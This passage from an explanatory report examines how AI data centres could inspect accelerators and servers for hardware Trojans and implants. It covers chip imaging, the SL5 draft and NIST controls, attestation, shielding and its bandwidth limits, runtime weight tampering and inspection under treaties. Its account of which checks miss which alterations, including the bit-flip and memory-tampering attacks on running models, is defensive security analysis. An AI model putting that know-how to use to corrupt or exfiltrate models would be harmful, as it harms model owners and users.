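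Synchrotrons are shared facilities, so a chip buyer must wait for beam time. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* notes that every region with a significant chip industry has one. It adds that the cost is high but considered comparable to that of transmission electron microscopy. Aeppli suggested in 2017 that chip makers might pay for their own beamlines, as drug companies already do. A dedicated beamline would shorten the wait but would not by itself make each scan faster.

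Several synchrotrons have improved since the 2024 record. Holler (2026) reports that PSI has upgraded the Swiss Light Source to a fourth-generation machine and given the chip-imaging beamline entirely new optics designed for coherent X-rays. The group also built a fast shutter to cope with the expected X-ray power. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes laminography of an integrated circuit at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source in the United States. The microscope forms images with a lens, so it does not have to recover the phase.

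*BeST* (November 2026) describes work at PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg, where researchers used ptychographic tomography to image part of an STM32 microcontroller, a commercial chip made with a 40-nanometre process. The reconstruction has 8.8-nanometre voxels, although the actual resolution may be coarser. The main advance is in the software, which fits a three-dimensional model directly to the diffraction patterns instead of first computing a flat image for each angle.

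Speed remains the main limitation. Holler expected in 2017 that better sources, instruments and detectors could make the method 10,000 times faster, and Levi and Aeppli wrote in 2022 that scans of entire chips within hours should be possible after a few years of improvements. In September 2025, Aidukas and colleagues wrote that X-ray methods of this kind still lacked the throughput to inspect chips on a large scale. They are working on scans that exploit chips' flat layers, which should reduce both scan time and radiation dose.

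Laboratory instruments are also improving, though their resolution is coarser. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a resolution of about 80 nanometres on a chip's wiring with a laboratory X-ray source. An inspector could use such an instrument to check the wider wires in the upper layers without waiting for time at a synchrotron, but it could not resolve the lowest layers of a current processor.

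Laboratory laminography is closer to practical use for the larger connections inside a package. Dreier and Hållstedt, who work for Excillum, an X-ray source maker with a commercial interest in the method, imaged a stack of eight memory dies on a sample from a graphics-processor wafer. They could see the 5-micrometre-wide vertical connections and defects in 20-micrometre-wide solder bumps. An extra die in such a stack should be visible at this scale, and the inspector would not have to thin the silicon. However, a finished accelerator with its heat spreader attached would be harder to image than a wafer sample.

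## Inspection requirements for AI data centres

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large model's weights take up about a terabyte, so a thief could steal the product of a very expensive training run by copying it onto a small drive. Encryption can protect weights in storage, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before computing with them. An implant or hardware Trojan in the right place could then read or change them.

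AI companies buy servers by the thousand, in nearly identical batches from few suppliers. Inspectors therefore have many units to compare, but a change made at a supplier could be in every one. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call the hardware supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and blame the intense demand for AI hardware.

### The SL5 draft

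*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March as version 0.1, proposes rules for protecting the most valuable models from the most capable states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Contributors to the draft include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

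The draft assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of published research. Huang estimated that an implant in a wafer-level package would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which would be a small expense for such an adversary.

The draft takes controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security requirements, and adds guidance for AI companies. Control SR-10 covers physical inspection. Companies should inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing. These techniques can expose many added parts and counterfeits, but none would reliably find a hardware Trojan made of a few logic gates.

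Another control, SR-5(2), asks companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check three security features:

- The accelerator must stop the host (the server's main processor and its software) from reading protected memory.
- It must produce valid cryptographic proof of its identity and firmware.
- It must reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature.

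These tests could catch a missing or broken feature, but they would probably miss a dormant Trojan. For example, a Trojan might switch off the memory protection when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ such numbers, so a laboratory that tried a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all.

### Sample sizes, instruments and pass marks

NIST's original text for SR-10 has blanks where the organisation specifies which systems to inspect and whether to inspect them at random, at a set frequency or after a warning sign, such as a change of packaging or factory. Thiergart and colleagues fill in similar blanks elsewhere. For example, they want companies to rescreen their most trusted staff every 13 months. For SR-10, they give no frequency, sample size or pass mark, and their list of open questions does not mention hardware inspection.

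One company could therefore scan every board by CT while another took flat X-ray images of five servers out of 10,000, and both could claim to comply. Small samples are normal in other fields. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA)*, a set of NASA slides (Ochs, 2025), gives one to five as the most common sample size for taking electronic parts apart, depending on cost. That makes sense for a manufacturing defect that affects a whole production lot, but if only 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of five would miss them 95% of the time.

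"Radiographic examination" is also vague, because it could mean either a flat X-ray or a CT scan. The extra die in the O.MG cable was practically invisible in a flat X-ray image but visible under CT. The draft could at least have cited the *Standard Practice for Radiographic Examination of Semiconductors and Electronic Components* from ASTM, an American standards body. It gives minimum requirements for imaging sealed parts and instructions for limiting and recording the radiation dose. But it concerns defects such as loose particles and misplaced wires, so it would not establish which differences between two server boards should count as suspicious.

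A pass mark is important because even clean boards differ. If software raises five false alarms per board, a company in a hurry to install its servers has a strong incentive to dismiss small differences. A standard could require a written explanation of each difference, or the rejection of any board with an unexplained part above a set size.

Periodic inspection raises further problems. Someone could intercept and tamper with a server that leaves the building for an X-ray, so the company would need a scanner inside the secure area. The scanner's own computer would also need inspecting. Radiation doses also add up. At Lumafield's example rate, a ten-minute scan once a year for five years would deliver a total of about 1,650 rads, which is below Lumafield's damage thresholds for memory chips but more than 100 times Microchip's limit for its sensitive FPGAs.

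Thiergart and colleagues say this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A company can choose a scanner later, but reference data is harder to postpone, because a buyer who wants layout files or factory X-ray images has the most bargaining power before signing the order. The draft's contract requirements cover the accelerators' security features and a chance to test them, but not layout files or images.

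### What NIST asks for

The SL5 draft refers companies to SP 800-161, NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), for hardware inspection. This general guide also tells organisations to inspect critical systems before use and periodically afterwards, and to put inspection requirements in their contracts with suppliers, but its version of SR-10 does not specify any inspection instrument.

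The SL5 draft's three techniques appear in SP 800-161, in the same order, in a fictional scenario about industrial espionage. A chip company is considering using a foreign factory to make a critical aerospace part, and the government of that country has a history of stealing technology. The buyers already use radiography, material analysis, electrical testing and accelerated ageing of samples. A committee still estimates a 30% chance that the foreign government could and would make a harmful change without detection, exploit an unknown weakness or help an ally do so.

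The 30% is an invented figure that combines motive with ability, so it isn't the miss rate of an X-ray test. The committee considers responding with better tracking of parts, tighter control of information or a different supplier, none of which adds physical testing. It estimates that changing supplier would raise costs by 40% and reduce the impact by 80%.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is specifically about AI data centres. NIST published it in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It warns that states may plant back doors in servers, accelerators and network equipment, but leaves the supply chain, buildings and staff to a separate project. For hardware, it recommends a root of trust (a protected component that checks software before it runs) and confidential computing (which keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine).

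| Guidance | Timing | Method | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-161, control SR-10 | Before use, then periodically | Not specified | Critical systems at a minimum |
| SP 800-239 draft | Whenever the hardware starts or runs | Root of trust, confidential computing | Not specified |
| SL5 draft, control SR-10 | Before first use, then periodically | Radiography, material analysis and electrical testing, as examples | Not specified |
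| SL5 draft, control SR-5(2) | Before acceptance | Tests of three security features | "A sample" |

### Attestation and firmware checks

Cryptographic attestation lets a chip prove its identity and report which firmware it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key $k$ into the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash $h$, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the firmware. The owner sends a random number $n$, and the chip replies with $h$ and a signature

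$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(h, n)$$

The owner checks the signature with the matching public key and compares $h$ with the manufacturer's published value. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

The owner can run this check on every accelerator each time it starts, without opening the server. The check would expose many of the firmware changes that an X-ray cannot show. It provides much less evidence about the physical hardware. An extra chip on the board does not change $h$ unless it alters the firmware that the accelerator measures, and a Trojan in the circuit that computes $h$ could supply the expected value. Somebody who extracted $k$ could forge responses from a chip that was not there.

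Current products also fall short of the SL5 draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. In a 2025 talk, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan listed attestation, memory protection and connections between chips as areas where accelerator clusters needed more work.

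### Tamper-resistant chips

Tamper resistance makes a chip harder to probe or modify after it leaves the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want it to cover an accelerator's computing cores and memory, because both hold unencrypted data. A chip that detects an attack could erase its secrets.

In November 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported that AMD was building "backside protection" into the silicon itself. The article's picture shows a Versal Gen 2, a chip with reconfigurable logic, so the feature may not extend to AMD's AI accelerators. Protecting the back of a die makes sense because an attacker can use a laser to read the state of transistors through it.

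Inspectors also want to look through the back of the die. Huang's infrared method depends on light passing through the silicon, and Puschner and colleagues milled their chips from the back. A protective layer that blocked light, or that destroyed the circuit when removed, would make the chip harder to attack but also harder to inspect. Manufacturers could supply a few unprotected samples, but the buyer would then have to trust that the protected chips had the same circuit.

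Tamper resistance also comes too late to stop changes made at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could install back doors "that bypass all other security mechanisms". They ask chip makers to use anti-tamper measures during design and production. A buyer can require these measures in a contract but can't easily verify them.

### Isolating the network

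Network isolation can limit what an implant achieves even if no inspector finds it. The SL5 draft cuts the company's most sensitive network off from the outside world and puts the machines that handle weights in even more restricted areas. Hardware limits how fast data can leave those areas. If the weights take up $S$ bits and the limit is $B$ bits per second, copying them takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

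A terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so at 25 kilobits per second the theft would take about ten years. The draft does not set an actual limit. According to the draft, the method works only if the model is much larger than the results it has to send out.

An implant with a radio, such as FIREWALK, could bypass that limit. The draft therefore requires shielding around the secure area and shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. A 10-milliwatt transmitter at 1 GHz inside such a rack could send at most about 230 bits per second to a receiver with a simple antenna 30 metres away, because of thermal noise. This rate assumes perfect equipment and no further shielding, so the building's own shielding would reduce it. At 230 bits per second, sending a terabyte would take more than 1,000 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a second,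 so shielding protects weights much better than it protects short secrets.

Isolation also does little against sabotage. An implant that corrupts a calculation does not need to send anything out.

### A model altered after it has loaded

Research published in October 2026 by the security company Eclypsium shows how someone could change a model's answers without changing any parts. Garland (2026) says in Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that Nvidia took part in the demonstration. Eclypsium sells products for protecting infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Nvidia's involvement makes the findings more credible because Nvidia has less reason to exaggerate weaknesses around its own hardware.

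A data centre typically checks a model's files before loading them. While the model runs, its weights and instructions are held in the server's or accelerator's memory, where a component with enough privileges can change them after the check. Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified files and the running model an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

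*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the target as the hardware under the models. But an attacker can work through firmware and ordinary software, and *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) calls the host machine the easiest target. A small change could make a model that writes code choose an unsafe component or weaken a security check. The server would look the same in an X-ray, and a few altered numbers in memory would hardly change how much heat it gives off.

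An attacker may need to change very little. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that a University of Toronto team cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in an accelerator's memory. One bit can have this effect because computers store weights as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. The owner would soon notice a model that got nearly everything wrong, so a subtle bias like those Eclypsium describes could do more harm.

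A subtle change could also be mistaken for a fault. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass factory tests and sometimes produce wrong results without any error message. Running the same calculation on two machines and comparing the answers could expose faults and sabotage, though it would take extra computing. The machines should come from different suppliers, because two with the same Trojan might make the same mistake.

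| Change | X-ray or CT | Attestation at start-up | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip added to the board | Often visible | Usually missed | Limits theft of weights, but not sabotage |
| Altered firmware | Invisible | Detected if the chip measures that firmware | Limits theft of weights, but not sabotage |
| Trojan in the accelerator's die | Invisible at ordinary resolution | Could be missed | Limits theft of weights, but not sabotage |
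| Weights altered in memory | Invisible | Missed | Does not correct the answers |

The SL5 draft would close part of the gap Eclypsium described by letting the accelerator deny the host access to its memory. Under the draft, attestation would also continue while the machine runs. An attacker who controlled the accelerator's own firmware might still get around both measures, so the signature check on that firmware is especially important.

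### Inspection under an agreement between states

A company that buys servers wants them free of implants. But if states agreed to limit AI training, the owner of a data centre could have a motive to alter its own chips to hide a forbidden training run. An importing state might also fear that the exporter had put a Trojan in the chips. Each side would therefore want to inspect hardware that the other controlled.

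In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made an early proposal for this kind of check. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save evidence of the weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of how it trained its models and use those records to account for the saved evidence. States would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

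Sampling is better suited to detecting a forbidden run on many chips than to finding a single bugged server. Suppose a state owned 100,000 chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If those chips still held evidence of the run, inspectors who examined 29 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the state could have altered the firmware or added a part that supplied false records, so the inspectors would also have to check the selected chips for tampering.

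Keeping track of chips also requires physical checks. Location trackers like those that American authorities reportedly hid in server shipments could show where a crate went, but not what later happened to the chips. Inspectors would also need to switch machines on to rule out non-working replicas like those alleged in the March 2026 smuggling case.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties would be no harder than the verification states had already managed for nuclear weapons. That preparation would have to include developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

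Under a 1987 arms control treaty, American inspectors X-rayed missile canisters leaving a Soviet factory at Votkinsk to check that they didn't contain a banned missile. The inspectors only needed to tell two known missiles apart, which took far less detail than finding a hidden circuit in a chip would. A scan detailed enough to find such a circuit would also reveal much of the chip's design, which few chip makers would willingly show to a rival state.

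*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Physical inspection matters most for the first three, because a state could tamper with the chips and the monitoring devices. The layers that rely on people could still work if inspectors missed an alteration.

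*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) looks for verification methods that would be feasible even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Under such assumptions, neither side can simply trust monitoring equipment that the other has built, so physical inspection has to cover that equipment as well as the data centre.

A monitoring device could be much easier to inspect than an accelerator because it may not need the newest chips. Puschner and colleagues found every change on their 90 nm chip, but they tested no chip as advanced as a 4 nm accelerator. Designers could also make inspection easier by avoiding logic cells that look alike under the microscope.

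The two states could then build 100 identical devices, choose 50 at random to take apart and install the rest. If five of the 100 were altered, the 50 taken apart would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Destroying half a batch is affordable for a simple device, but not for AI accelerators.
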